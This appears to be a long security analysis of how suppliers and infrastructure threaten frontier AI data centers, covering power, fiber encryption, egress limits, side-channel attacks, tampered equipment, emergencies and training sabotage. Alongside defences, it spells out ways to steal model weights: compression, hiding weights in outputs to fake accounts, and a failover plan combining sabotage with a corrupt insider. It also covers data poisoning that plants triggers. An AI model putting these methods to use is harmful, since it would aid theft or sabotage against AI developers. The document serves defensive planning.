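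Turbine makers also gain influence because they sell the machines and many of the spare parts, and buyers of large models now wait years for delivery. SpaceX plans to spend another $2.8 billion on turbines, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing reveals Musk’s clean energy contradiction*. Its data centers run "significantly on natural gas and gas turbine technology", according to a line from the company's filing quoted in ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. The same post mentions a gigawatt-scale battery installation paired with turbines. Batteries can cover a turbine's sudden failure, but not a long interruption of gas.

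The permit has been the most visible weakness at Southaven so far. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. The NAACP alleges that xAI installed at least 27 turbines, with at least 495 megawatts of capacity, without permits between August and December 2025, according to Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. It is asking the court to make xAI stop running unpermitted turbines, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

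xAI had some reason to think that it was safe. In July 2025 the state's regulator told the company that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* reported that the regulator still maintained that those turbines needed no permit. But on October 30, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state's view did not bind the court, that the turbines did not count as mobile sources, and that the case could proceed.

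xAI also had powerful support. The Justice Department intervened on its side, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security, as DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reported. The court refused the Justice Department's attempt to end the case on October 19.

The penalty could be up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation per day, the total would be up to $3.4 million a day. SpaceX can afford that. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or about $41 million a day. An order to switch off 495 megawatts would harm availability much more than the fine would. It could also affect customers who rent computing there and have no say over the turbines.

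Putting a data center next to another company's power plant doesn't necessarily free it from the grid operator's control. Under the Texas law, ERCOT studies any plan to connect a new large load directly to an existing plant, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas has adopted a rule for approving such plans, with or without conditions. The law firm White & Case describes one approval, for the developer Crusoe's data center beside the Goodnight wind farm. The data center must disconnect fully from ERCOT's system, without compensation, if ERCOT orders it to in a transmission emergency. The commission treated this as a risk the developer had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

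On-site generation protects availability best when the company also keeps a grid connection large enough to run the whole site. Suppose the gas plant falls short 0.5% of the time, including pipeline failures, and the grid is down 0.1% of the time. If these failures were independent, they would overlap for less than three minutes a year, but a single winter storm could cause both and leave the site short of power for days. To get a grid connection that large, the company also has to go back into the queue for grid connections.

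## Can a fiber carrier steal the weights?

A fiber carrier can't read model weights that cross its network if the AI company encrypts them and keeps the keys to itself, but the carrier can still cut the connection. How much the company has to rely on encryption to keep the weights secret depends on who runs the equipment at each end of the cable.

With leased capacity, the company's data passes through the carrier's equipment alongside other customers' traffic. With dark fiber, the company rents unlit strands of glass from the carrier and attaches its own lasers and receivers. A company can also own the strands, either by laying a cable or by buying strands in someone else's cable.

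| Arrangement | Who could copy unencrypted traffic | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Leased capacity | The carrier's administrators, remotely, because its equipment handles every bit | The same administrators, with one command |
| Dark fiber | The carrier's technicians, by attaching a tap at a joint or in a hut that houses amplifiers | Anyone who can reach the cable, including the carrier's repair crews |
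| Owned fiber | Anyone who opens a duct or manhole and attaches a tap | Anyone who can reach the cable |

Someone can tap a fiber without breaking it by bending it sharply, which leaks a little light that a sensitive receiver can read. Leased capacity carries a further risk. According to the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues build on, customers of commercial telecommunications services share components and management systems, which may increase risk despite the security terms in a contract. Owning the fiber keeps the carrier's staff away from it, but nobody can guard hundreds of kilometers of cable.

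States do tap the fiber links between data centers. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that US and British intelligence had been copying unencrypted traffic on Google's and Yahoo's internal links. Both companies then encrypted those links.

An encryptor at each site encrypts all outgoing traffic and attaches a short code computed from the data and a key, so the other site can reject altered traffic. If only the two sites hold the keys, the carrier is just an availability dependency under all three arrangements. But some carriers sell encryption as part of the service and manage the keys themselves. A company that buys this service also depends on its carrier for confidentiality.

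### What encryption leaves exposed

An eavesdropper can still see how much traffic passes and when. A two-terabyte burst from a training site to a site that serves customers might reveal that a new model is finished. The company can hide the burst by filling the link with meaningless data around the clock. This also makes recording expensive, because a full link at 100 gigabits per second carries about 1.1 petabytes a day and the eavesdropper can't tell which two terabytes contain the model.

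Flawed encryptors and stolen keys are more serious because they expose the weights themselves. A bug might make the keys predictable, or an administrator might sell them. The thief also needs the encrypted traffic, which a carrier could supply even though it can't decrypt the traffic by itself. Well-designed systems limit the damage by creating new keys for each session and destroying them afterward, so a key stolen today can't decrypt traffic recorded last month.

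An eavesdropper could also store the encrypted traffic until someone finds a way to decrypt it. The usual concern is the exchange in which two encryptors agree on a key, because older methods rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST published replacement methods in 2024, and a company can avoid the exchange by sending keys between sites with a trusted courier. Weights decrypted ten years from now would also be worth far less than they are today.

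The SL5 draft guards against flawed encryptors mainly by pairing devices from different suppliers, following a US National Security Agency (NSA) principle called the "Rule of Two". Both devices must meet the third of four levels in a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that is enough, or whether SL5 needs the NSA-certified encryptors available only to the government and its contractors.

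They also ask whether long-distance links can be secured against states at all, even with several encryptors in series. If they can't, the draft would have to keep its requirement to send large transfers on encrypted drives.

Harris and Harris are more pessimistic. A footnote in their Gladstone AI report states, based on conversations with former cyber operators, that dark fiber between data centers is "highly vulnerable to established nation-state attacks", but they write that the details are not public. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reported that an unredacted version of their report had circulated in the White House, but outsiders can't check the footnote's claim. The footnote also doesn't mention encryption. If the operators meant taps on unencrypted fiber, the fix is to encrypt it. If they knew a way past good encryptors, data centers might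 have to stop sending weights over long links, which would be far more expensive, and a footnote without public details is weak evidence for doing that.

### The link as a way out

An intruder who already controls a server with readable weights can send them out, whereas an eavesdropper has to wait for the weights to cross the link and then break the encryption. IAPS lists the main network, the management network and covert channels as possible ways out. The carrier would deliver the stolen data without knowing what it is, so vetting the carrier would not prevent this kind of theft.

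The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the speed of the exit. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the model to 1.15 bits per weight.

| Speed available to the thief | Two terabytes | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 12 seconds |
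| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 13 days |

At the highest speed, the theft is over before anyone can respond to an alarm. An egress limit, which restricts outgoing data, is meant to hold every thief to the lowest speed. An uncompressed transfer would then take months, giving defenders time to notice it.

A limit set in software fails if an intruder takes over the machine that enforces it, so Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes outgoing cables that physically cannot exceed the limit. Optical splitters would copy the outgoing signal to several separate monitors, some built from unusual hardware so that one back door could not disable them all. Incoming data needs no such limit. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design with data diodes, links that physically carry data in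 only one direction. The tradeoff is limited connectivity and fixed software, and the report recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls, which it expected to tighten over time until stealing weights undetected would be very difficult. It added that weights might eventually have to move to networks with no outside connection. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), egress limits were still among the ten controls the company listed in August 2026. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how tight the limits have become. Its protections still do not cover state attackers with novel methods.

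### When the limits stop working

Egress limits work only if the legitimate output is small compared with the weights. Redwood Research argues that this may hold for a lab's best model, because a lab that expected to generate far more text than it trained on would get more from spending the money on training a better model. The argument is weaker for cheaper models that serve huge numbers of users.

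A site that generates a trillion tokens a day, at about 17 bits per token, sends out 17 trillion bits, slightly more than the size of the two-terabyte model. A limit loose enough for those customers would let a thief who controlled all the outgoing traffic take the model in a day. A lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research, the case the SL5 draft is meant for, can set a much lower limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments that weaker models then carry out.

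Compressing the answers also helps. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict the text, so they had to send only the information it failed to predict. With small models tuned to the topic, they reduced ordinary chat text to about a tenth of its size. Asking the large model for a terse rewrite first reduced it to about 3% of the original size. At that ratio, the trillion tokens would take half a trillion bits, and copying the full model out at the same rate would take a month.

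In their most extreme method, a small model outside the protected area writes the response and sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions, receiving ten bits in reply. In tests with Anthropic's Claude models, among benchmark problems that the small model had failed and a larger model had solved, the small model then solved 23 to 72% of the easier ones and 7 to 38% of the harder ones. But much of the gain came from the extra thinking. On grade-school math, ten answers from the large model corrected 23% of the failures, while the small model corrected 19% by answering its own questions. On competition math, the small model did better without the large model's help. Ten bits may therefore be too few to replace access to the strong model.

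Thieves can also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that an ordinary compressed model must be ready to run, while a thief can spend weeks repairing a damaged copy. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it briefly. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

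The results for larger models are less clear. The score of a model with seven billion weights, compressed to about 1.5 bits each, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it received much less retraining. The paper's most alarming figure, 160-fold compression of a 70-billion-weight model, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. Brown and colleagues did not fully test whether that model still worked. A developer setting a limit should allow for a tenfold reduction, but the evidence for a hundredfold reduction is weak.

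Large legitimate outputs can do even more damage to a limit than compression. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has taken over the servers and hides pieces of the model in answers to fake customer accounts. The theft takes as long as the size of the stolen copy divided by the number of bits that the thief can hide each day. Their figures are a model with 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 fake accounts, and hidden data in a tenth of the output, which give these times:

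| What each account receives per day | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The 32-fold compression is optimistic for the thief, since the smaller model lost eight points on MMLU at nearly that ratio. But a thief can get even an uncompressed model out within hours if the same servers also send out video. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model apart from the systems that produce images and speech, so that only text has to leave its servers. This does not work for a model that generates the images itself.

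Defenders can also make hidden data harder to send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines egress limits with checks on the model's outputs and recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request. An intruder then can't start a transfer from inside without also arranging requests from outside.

Redwood Research's 2024 post estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits would cheaply stop every theft that did not get past physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be useful. Both figures seem reasonable for text. Upload limits don't stop someone from walking out with a drive, or an intruder from running the model inside the data center.

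### Cut cables and shared ducts

Carriers affect uptime much more than secrecy. Most cable cuts are accidents, often caused by construction crews. Repairs usually take hours because a crew has to find the break, dig up the cable and join the strands. A break under a river can take much longer to repair.

A second carrier helps only if its cable takes a different route. Carriers rent ducts and strands from one another, and their cables follow the same railways, roads and bridges, so two carriers' cables can share a trench. In July 2001, a freight train caught fire in a Baltimore tunnel and burned through several carriers' cables, slowing internet traffic well beyond the city.

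Suppose each of two routes is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If they cross the same bridge, and failures there cause a tenth of each route's downtime, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. The company therefore needs maps of the physical cable paths, including where each enters the building, and a contract that forbids the carrier from rerouting its traffic without notice. An extra encrypted route adds little risk of theft, as long as the egress limit covers all the routes together.

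A training run inside one building can continue through a fiber cut because its accelerators communicate over internal cables. A run spread over several sites normally has to stop when the sites next need to exchange data. If two sites with 50,000 accelerators each wait ten hours for a repair, the company loses a million accelerator-hours.

Multi-site training also conflicts with egress limits. At each step, the sites exchange gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight. Without compression, a full set of gradients for the trillion-weight model is also two terabytes. A link of ten terabits per second could carry it in 1.6 seconds, but a thief could send the whole model over that link just as quickly.

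Training methods that exchange updates less often can use slower links. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues describe sites that train separately and synchronize once a day by physically delivering drives. The courier, like a fiber carrier, could delay the encrypted data but not read it.

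## When does an outage risk turn into a theft risk?

A supplier that could only cause an outage becomes a theft risk when its product or access gives someone a path to readable weights or their keys. For example, a cooling vendor's remote login might lead to the servers, or a fire alarm might empty the building and unlock its doors. A criminal group or a corrupt contractor could exploit either today. Measuring a chip's emissions or hiding a device in a power transformer takes more skill and money. Public experiments with emissions have recovered only a tiny fraction of what a thief would need to copy a frontier model.

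### A vendor's remote login

Makers of chillers, generators and UPS units often monitor their equipment remotely so that they can spot a failing part before it stops working. This requires a connection into the building. If an attacker steals a maker's password and the equipment shares a network with the servers, the attacker can try to reach the servers through the equipment.

The route from the cooling plant to the servers is often a computer that legitimately connects to both. Many operators use monitoring software that collects readings from both the cooling plant and the servers' BMCs, and a leak detector in a liquid-cooled rack may need to switch off a server. Someone who took over such a system could reach the management network and, on servers without confidential computing, the weights.

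In the best-known example, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target in late 2013 after getting in with a password from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. Fazio said its connection to Target was only for billing, contracts and project management, although people often describe the attack as a break-in through the air conditioning. The attackers still got from that connection to the checkout terminals. A data center that cuts off its contractors' access to the chillers therefore also has to check which systems an attacker could reach through their invoicing accounts.

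Data center equipment has similar weaknesses. In May 2025, CISA warned of two flaws in network cards that connect power and cooling equipment from Vertiv, a major supplier, to monitoring systems. One let an attacker bypass the login, and the other could let an attacker run code on the card. CISA knew of no attacks that used them. The card is a small computer, so an attacker who controlled it could try to reach other machines on its network.

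Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) quotes Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, as saying that people overlook cooling, fire suppression and access control systems. Ferrante was worried about someone shutting down the computers, not stealing from them, and no public case links stolen weights to a power or cooling vendor's access. But according to the same article, a service company called Salute works for 80% of the world's data center operators. If a company like that kept its customers' passwords in one place, someone who stole them could get into many sites.

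A thief who gets into the network that holds the weights can take the whole model as fast as the outgoing connection allows. Some vendors install their own cellular modems to avoid using the site's network, and these could also bypass the site's limit on outgoing data. The operator has to either apply the limit to these modems or remove them.

To restore the separation, the operator can put the power and cooling controls on a network that shares no computers with the servers, and can send readings to the vendor through a data diode. The vendor can then watch the equipment but not adjust it, so some repairs will take longer. Thiergart and colleagues require the network that holds the weights to have no outside connections. The operator can check any of these arrangements simply by giving a tester the vendor's password and seeing what else the tester can reach.

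### What a chip's emissions reveal

A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. An eavesdropper who records these signals could try to learn the model's architecture, an encryption key or the weights themselves. The architecture and the key are tiny compared with the weights.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights one at a time. It predicted how the chip's emissions would vary for each possible value of a weight, then chose the value whose prediction best matched the recordings. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of recordings by combining signals from several calculations that use the same weight, and also tried the method from a distance. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack called ModelSpy, which tried to learn only the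 architecture, using an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. All three papers passed peer review.

| Experiment | Device | Position of the eavesdropper | Model | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones | Probe at the chip | An image model with millions of weights | 9,564 weights on one board and 316 on the other |
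| Kraken, close up | One Jetson board | Probe at the chip | A two-layer image model | All 288 weights in the first layer |
| Kraken, at a distance | An RTX 4090 consumer graphics card | 1 meter away, through glass | Llama 3.2 with one billion weights | One weight, and short lists of candidates for two others |
| ModelSpy | Five consumer graphics cards | Up to 6 meters away, or behind a wall | Models with 2 to 152 layers | Most of the architecture, but no weights |

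The BarraCUDA attack needed up to ten days of measurements, then five or six minutes of computing per weight. At six minutes each, five million weights would take 57 years on one computer or three weeks on a thousand. The BarraCUDA paper reasonably concludes that a rich company or a state could copy a whole model of that size. A trillion weights would take 11 million years on one computer, or 11 years on a million. Better methods will reduce these times, but the thief would still have to repeat the computation for every weight.

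Data center hardware also makes the measurements harder. A large accelerator has many more cores working at once than a Jetson board, so a thief might need several probes on each chip, and a frontier model runs on many chips. The probes also have to go where the heatsink or cold plate normally sits, and a busy accelerator overheats within seconds without cooling.

The distant version of Kraken avoids that problem but recovers far less. The researchers made two million recordings and assumed they already knew the seven weights before the target. Even then, the method ranked the correct value first among 5,106 candidates for only one of three weights. The researchers write that exploiting this leak is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

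A company that fine-tunes an open model is more at risk from these attacks than a lab that trains its own. Some kinds of fine-tuning change only a small set of weights, so a thief has to recover only those and can download the rest. To copy a lab's own model, the thief has to recover all of the weights.

Architecture leaks much more easily. At one meter, ModelSpy correctly identified 97.6% of layer types and 94.0% of settings such as layer sizes. On one of the cards, accuracy for layer types was still 86.7% at five meters but fell to 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference, while a busy Wi-Fi router a meter from the computer reduced accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4%. In a data hall, the signals from thousands of accelerators would interfere with one another, probably much more than a router does, but the researchers did not test this.

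Power draw can also identify a model. *Energon* (2025) found that different language models produced distinct power patterns on an NVIDIA A40, a data center card. In a footnote, Harris and Harris describe a live demonstration in which hackers reconstructed a small model's architecture from the hardware's power consumption alone. The *Energon* result makes this account easier to believe, though Harris and Harris don't name the hardware or say where the hackers measured the power.

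Harris and Harris also consider it plausible that some states can copy weights directly from emissions "under certain conditions". Part of their supporting argument is redacted. A secret method might be much better than the public ones, but it would have to be many orders of magnitude better to copy weights. The demonstration they describe recovered only a model's architecture, which reveals almost nothing about its weights.

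An encryption key is a more realistic target because it is short and machines use it repeatedly. Researchers have extracted keys from smart cards this way since the 1990s and have more recently attacked AES, the most common cipher, from a distance. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and that secret chip designs make this hard for outsiders to check. None of the experiments above recovered a key from a data center accelerator, and a thief who did would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

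An eavesdropper might also target the model's outputs instead of its weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how to recover a language model's outputs and its users' prompts from the device's electromagnetic emissions. Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the assets that need protection, partly because a rival could use them for distillation.

NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* describes GATEBLEED, which exploits the way Intel processors switch off idle parts of the chip to save energy. A program on the same server measures the resulting delays. In tests, it could tell with 81% accuracy whether a piece of data had been in a model's training set, but it did not recover weights. Although the attack depends on how the chip manages power, an electric utility could not use it because it can't run programs on the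 server.

### What a utility or cooling firm could measure

An electric utility normally measures the power draw of the whole site. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) explains that utilities plan with site-level load profiles, while operators use much finer measurements. Suppose that changing one weight briefly altered an accelerator's power draw by a thousandth of a watt (an invented figure). At a 100-megawatt site, that would be one part in 100 billion, and the power draw of thousands of other chips would be changing at the same time. The utility might be able to tell when a large training run starts and stops, but not what the model's weights are.

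Heat carries even less information because metal and coolant take time to warm up. A cooling supplier that recorded the coolant temperature once a second, to a precision of one part in a thousand, would collect about ten bits a second, all about the average load. Sound is similarly limited. A microphone might pick up fans speeding up as a job starts, but fan noise wouldn't reveal individual calculations because the fans respond to temperature.

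Malicious code already on a server can send a signal on purpose. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) alternated between two kinds of work on a graphics card to make its magnetic field vary at chosen frequencies. A receiver up to 35 centimeters away picked up 133 bits per second, even when the computer was inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. They reached 14 meters at the same speed by using the card's radio emissions instead, but shielding can block those.

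At 133 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes about two seconds to send, while a two-terabyte model takes about 3,800 years. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) showed that an ordinary customer's program can make a graphics card's power draw rise and fall more than 6,000 times a second. The paper also analyzes electrical interference as another plausible way to send out data. Even if every cycle carried one bit to a receiver outside, sending the same model would take about 85 years.

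An electric utility could therefore receive a stolen key over its own power lines, but only if an accomplice's code is on the servers and the site lets the signal through. To stop the signal, the SL5 draft requires radio shielding around the protected rooms and dedicated power conditioning, which smooths out variations that someone on the power line could otherwise analyze. The walls must also muffle sound, and the openings for power, ventilation and fire suppression must not create gaps in the barrier.

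The Faraday cage experiment showed that shielding does not reliably stop low-frequency magnetic fields, but these fields weaken quickly with distance. Keeping unvetted people and equipment at least a few meters from the racks removes most of that risk.

Anyone with a few thousand dollars of radio equipment and the right training could probably repeat the architecture experiments on a single computer. Extracting a key from an accelerator in a working data center would probably take a well-funded team with an identical machine to practice on. No publicly known method can copy a frontier model this way.

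### Hidden parts in power equipment

A manufacturer, or someone who bribes its staff, could hide a device in power equipment before it reaches the site. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and did not learn how many products the experts had examined.

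The US Department of Energy responded that manufacturers often fail to disclose what their products can do, and that an undocumented function might not be malicious. That August, the Federal Highway Administration said in an advisory about roadside equipment that certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems had been found to contain undocumented cellular radios. Officials have not confirmed that anyone installed these radios for sabotage or used them to steal data.

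The evidence about transformers is weaker. Harris and Harris write that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics, but they don't give a model, a number or a technical description. In 2019 the US government diverted a Chinese-made transformer to Sandia National Laboratories, apparently for examination, and does not seem to have published any findings.

Even if all these reports are right, a radio in an inverter mainly threatens availability. Someone could use it to switch off the equipment remotely, but it has no connection to the memory that holds the weights. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a hidden circuit that does have such a connection. The circuit is designed for a chip with both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter. It takes weights from memory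 and hides one byte in the opening of each transmission.

Researchers could transmit the largest of their four test models within two hours over a fast, stable connection. Their prototype left out the accelerator and supplied the weights from outside, so it tested the transmission but not the link to memory. At an assumed 1,000 transmissions a second, a two-terabyte model would take 63 years to transmit. Data center accelerators normally have no Wi-Fi transmitter, so a saboteur at the chip factory would have to find another way to get the data out.

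Tampered power equipment is a greater threat to secrecy the closer it is to the chips. A power supply inside a rack could record the power draw of individual servers thousands of times a second and send the recordings out by radio. These recordings would be much clearer than anything the utility can measure, and might reveal a model's architecture or, if the chip is badly protected, help someone work out a cryptographic key. This risk is inferred from the laboratory experiments, and nobody has publicly reported finding such a device in a data center.

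A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed part. No AI company can do that, but a company can keep power equipment off the servers' network, search for unexpected radio signals, and take apart a sample of the units it buys. Radio shielding around the server room also blocks signals from a transmitter hidden inside. The large inverters and transformers usually stand outside the shielded area, but they are too far away there to measure individual chips.

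Hiding a device in factory-made equipment and getting that equipment to the right site generally takes a state, or a manufacturer willing to help one. A state that did this would probably gain more by using the equipment to cut the power than by using it for theft.

### Emergencies

No public record describes a thief using a data center emergency to copy model weights, so this risk is inferred. But according to Bloomberg Government, drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages, and companies have had few real opportunities to practice switching to another site.

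After a fire or flood, the operator needs electricians, plumbers and cleaning crews within hours, and may not have time to vet them or enough staff to escort them. One corrupt worker could plant an interposer or take a drive, and a group left alone with running servers might copy the whole model. A criminal could get this access by taking a job with a firm the operator is likely to call.

The operator can reduce the theft risk with little extra disruption because the site is already down. It can keep the damaged hall's servers switched off and withhold the decryption keys until the repair crews have left, so that the room contains only encrypted weights. Two qualified people then have to inspect the machines before anyone reloads the weights. The operator can also vet several repair firms in advance, so that it has an alternative if one is busy. The hardest case is a partial failure, when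 part of the hall is still serving customers and managers want the rest back quickly.

Fire safety measures can give an attacker another way in. Building codes generally require that people can get out without a key, and some electric locks release when the alarm sounds or the power fails. An attacker who sets off the alarm or hacks the access control system might be able to walk in as everyone else leaves. If the servers are still working, half an hour could be enough to copy a large model to a portable drive.

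The site can use doors that always open from the inside but stay locked from the outside, as long as firefighters have another way in. Guards should watch the exits during an evacuation, and the cameras need their own batteries. The operator could also have the servers erase their keys when the last person leaves, though every false alarm would then cause an outage.

Failover, the switch to another site when the first one stops, can move the weights somewhere less secure without anyone entering a building. Suppose a company keeps its best model in a heavily guarded facility and has a contract for emergency capacity in an ordinary cloud region. A thief with an accomplice among the cloud region's administrators only needs to shut down the guarded site, perhaps by damaging its substation. The company then sends the weights and keys to the cloud region, where the thief may be able to take the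 whole model through the accomplice. The attack on the substation looks like only sabotage.

This plan needs a saboteur and a corrupt insider but not a state's technology, so a capable criminal group could attempt it. Thiergart and colleagues guard against this by requiring every facility connected to the protected network to meet the same security rules. A second facility that meets those rules is very expensive. It is cheaper to run an older or smaller model at the backup site, which keeps most customers online without exposing the best model.

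The company should make this choice before an emergency and build it into its key management system. The system should release keys only to machines on its approved list, even when the main site is down. If one manager can add a machine to that list during an outage, a thief can get the keys by persuading that manager.

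## How much harm can sabotage do without any theft?

Sabotage can shut a data center for more than six months, destroy data permanently, or spoil a model while its training seems to be going well. Drone strikes in the Gulf did the first two to Amazon's cloud in 2026. There is less evidence of sabotaged training, partly because the victim may never notice it.

| Harm | When staff notice | What the company loses |
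|---|---|---|
| Stopped site | At once | The time offline and the work since the last checkpoint |
| Destroyed equipment or data | At once, though the full extent can take months to establish | The equipment, the wait for replacements, and any data with no copy elsewhere |
| Silent corruption of training | Weeks later, or never | All training since the corruption began, or the whole run if no clean checkpoint is left |

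### Stopped runs and checkpoints

When a training run stops, the company loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. With hourly checkpoints and a 20-minute restart, a brief stop sets the run back about 50 minutes. On 100,000 accelerators, that is about 83,000 accelerator-hours, or roughly $170,000 at an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour. Checkpoints don't shorten the outage itself, so in an outage lasting weeks, the idle time costs far more than the lost work.

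Engineers can't save constantly, because saving takes time. If a save pauses the run for *s* minutes and faults occur every *m* minutes on average, the interval between saves that wastes the least time is about √(2*sm*) minutes. At that interval, saving and redoing lost work take up about √(2*s*/*m*) of the run. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours. At that rate, with one-minute saves, the best interval is 19 minutes and the run loses about 10% of its time, not counting restarts.

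If a saboteur made faults four times as frequent, the loss would double to about 21%. Staff might blame bad hardware for quite a while because each fault would look routine. So a company has reason to investigate a rising fault rate even when checkpoints keep the loss manageable.

### Training that goes wrong quietly

In silent corruption, machines keep running but the data, code or arithmetic is wrong. Chips sometimes produce such errors by accident. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to silent errors, counting only those its engineers caught.

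In October 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied reports that the damage involved over 8,000 accelerators and more than $10 million, but later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. To do the same, an outside state would need to recruit someone with similar access or break into the same systems.

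Sabotaging a model's training can take only a small amount of bad data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number of documents needed did not grow with model size. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and planting subtler behavior might be much harder.

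Checkpoints help against corruption only if the company keeps old ones. Suppose corruption begins on day 20 of a run and engineers find it on day 50. If they have a clean checkpoint from day 19, they lose about a month of training. If they have only the last week's checkpoints, they have to start again, because all of those contain the corruption. At an assumed 20 terabytes each, 90 daily checkpoints would take up 1.8 petabytes. Storing them is a small expense compared with the run, but the company has to protect the whole archive against theft.

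Engineers can find corruption sooner by repeating randomly chosen training steps on different machines and comparing the results. If 1% of steps are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one bad step. The check requires software that gives identical results every time. It can't detect poisoned documents, because the machines process those correctly, so the company also needs to control who can change the training data and keep a record of every change.

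### The fire in South Korea

The September 2025 lithium battery fire at South Korea's national data center was an accident, but arson could have done the same damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*, the fire burned 384 battery packs and most of one floor, and took down 96 government systems. All but one had backups. The government permanently lost the other, G-Drive, where officials stored their files.

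Backups preserved the other data but did not keep the services running. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reported that staff had restored 73 of the 647 affected services by Monday afternoon, and that the government expected restoring the core systems to take up to a month. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cited figures from a lawmaker's office showing that none of the 96 systems had disaster recovery, meaning a second set of machines ready to take over.

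A fire could leave an AI company with its weights safe on a distant disk but no accelerators to run them on. Spare accelerators are hard to find at short notice. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the head of an Amazon partner company as saying that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, "objects" hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The authorities cut power to two clusters of data centers. AWS said recovery would take at least a day, according to The Express Tribune's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026).

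AWS confirmed that Iranian drones had struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Iran's Fars News Agency wrote that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a conflict.

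The estimated repair time kept growing. On April 30, AWS said repairs would take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* reports that AWS had already waived all March usage charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million.

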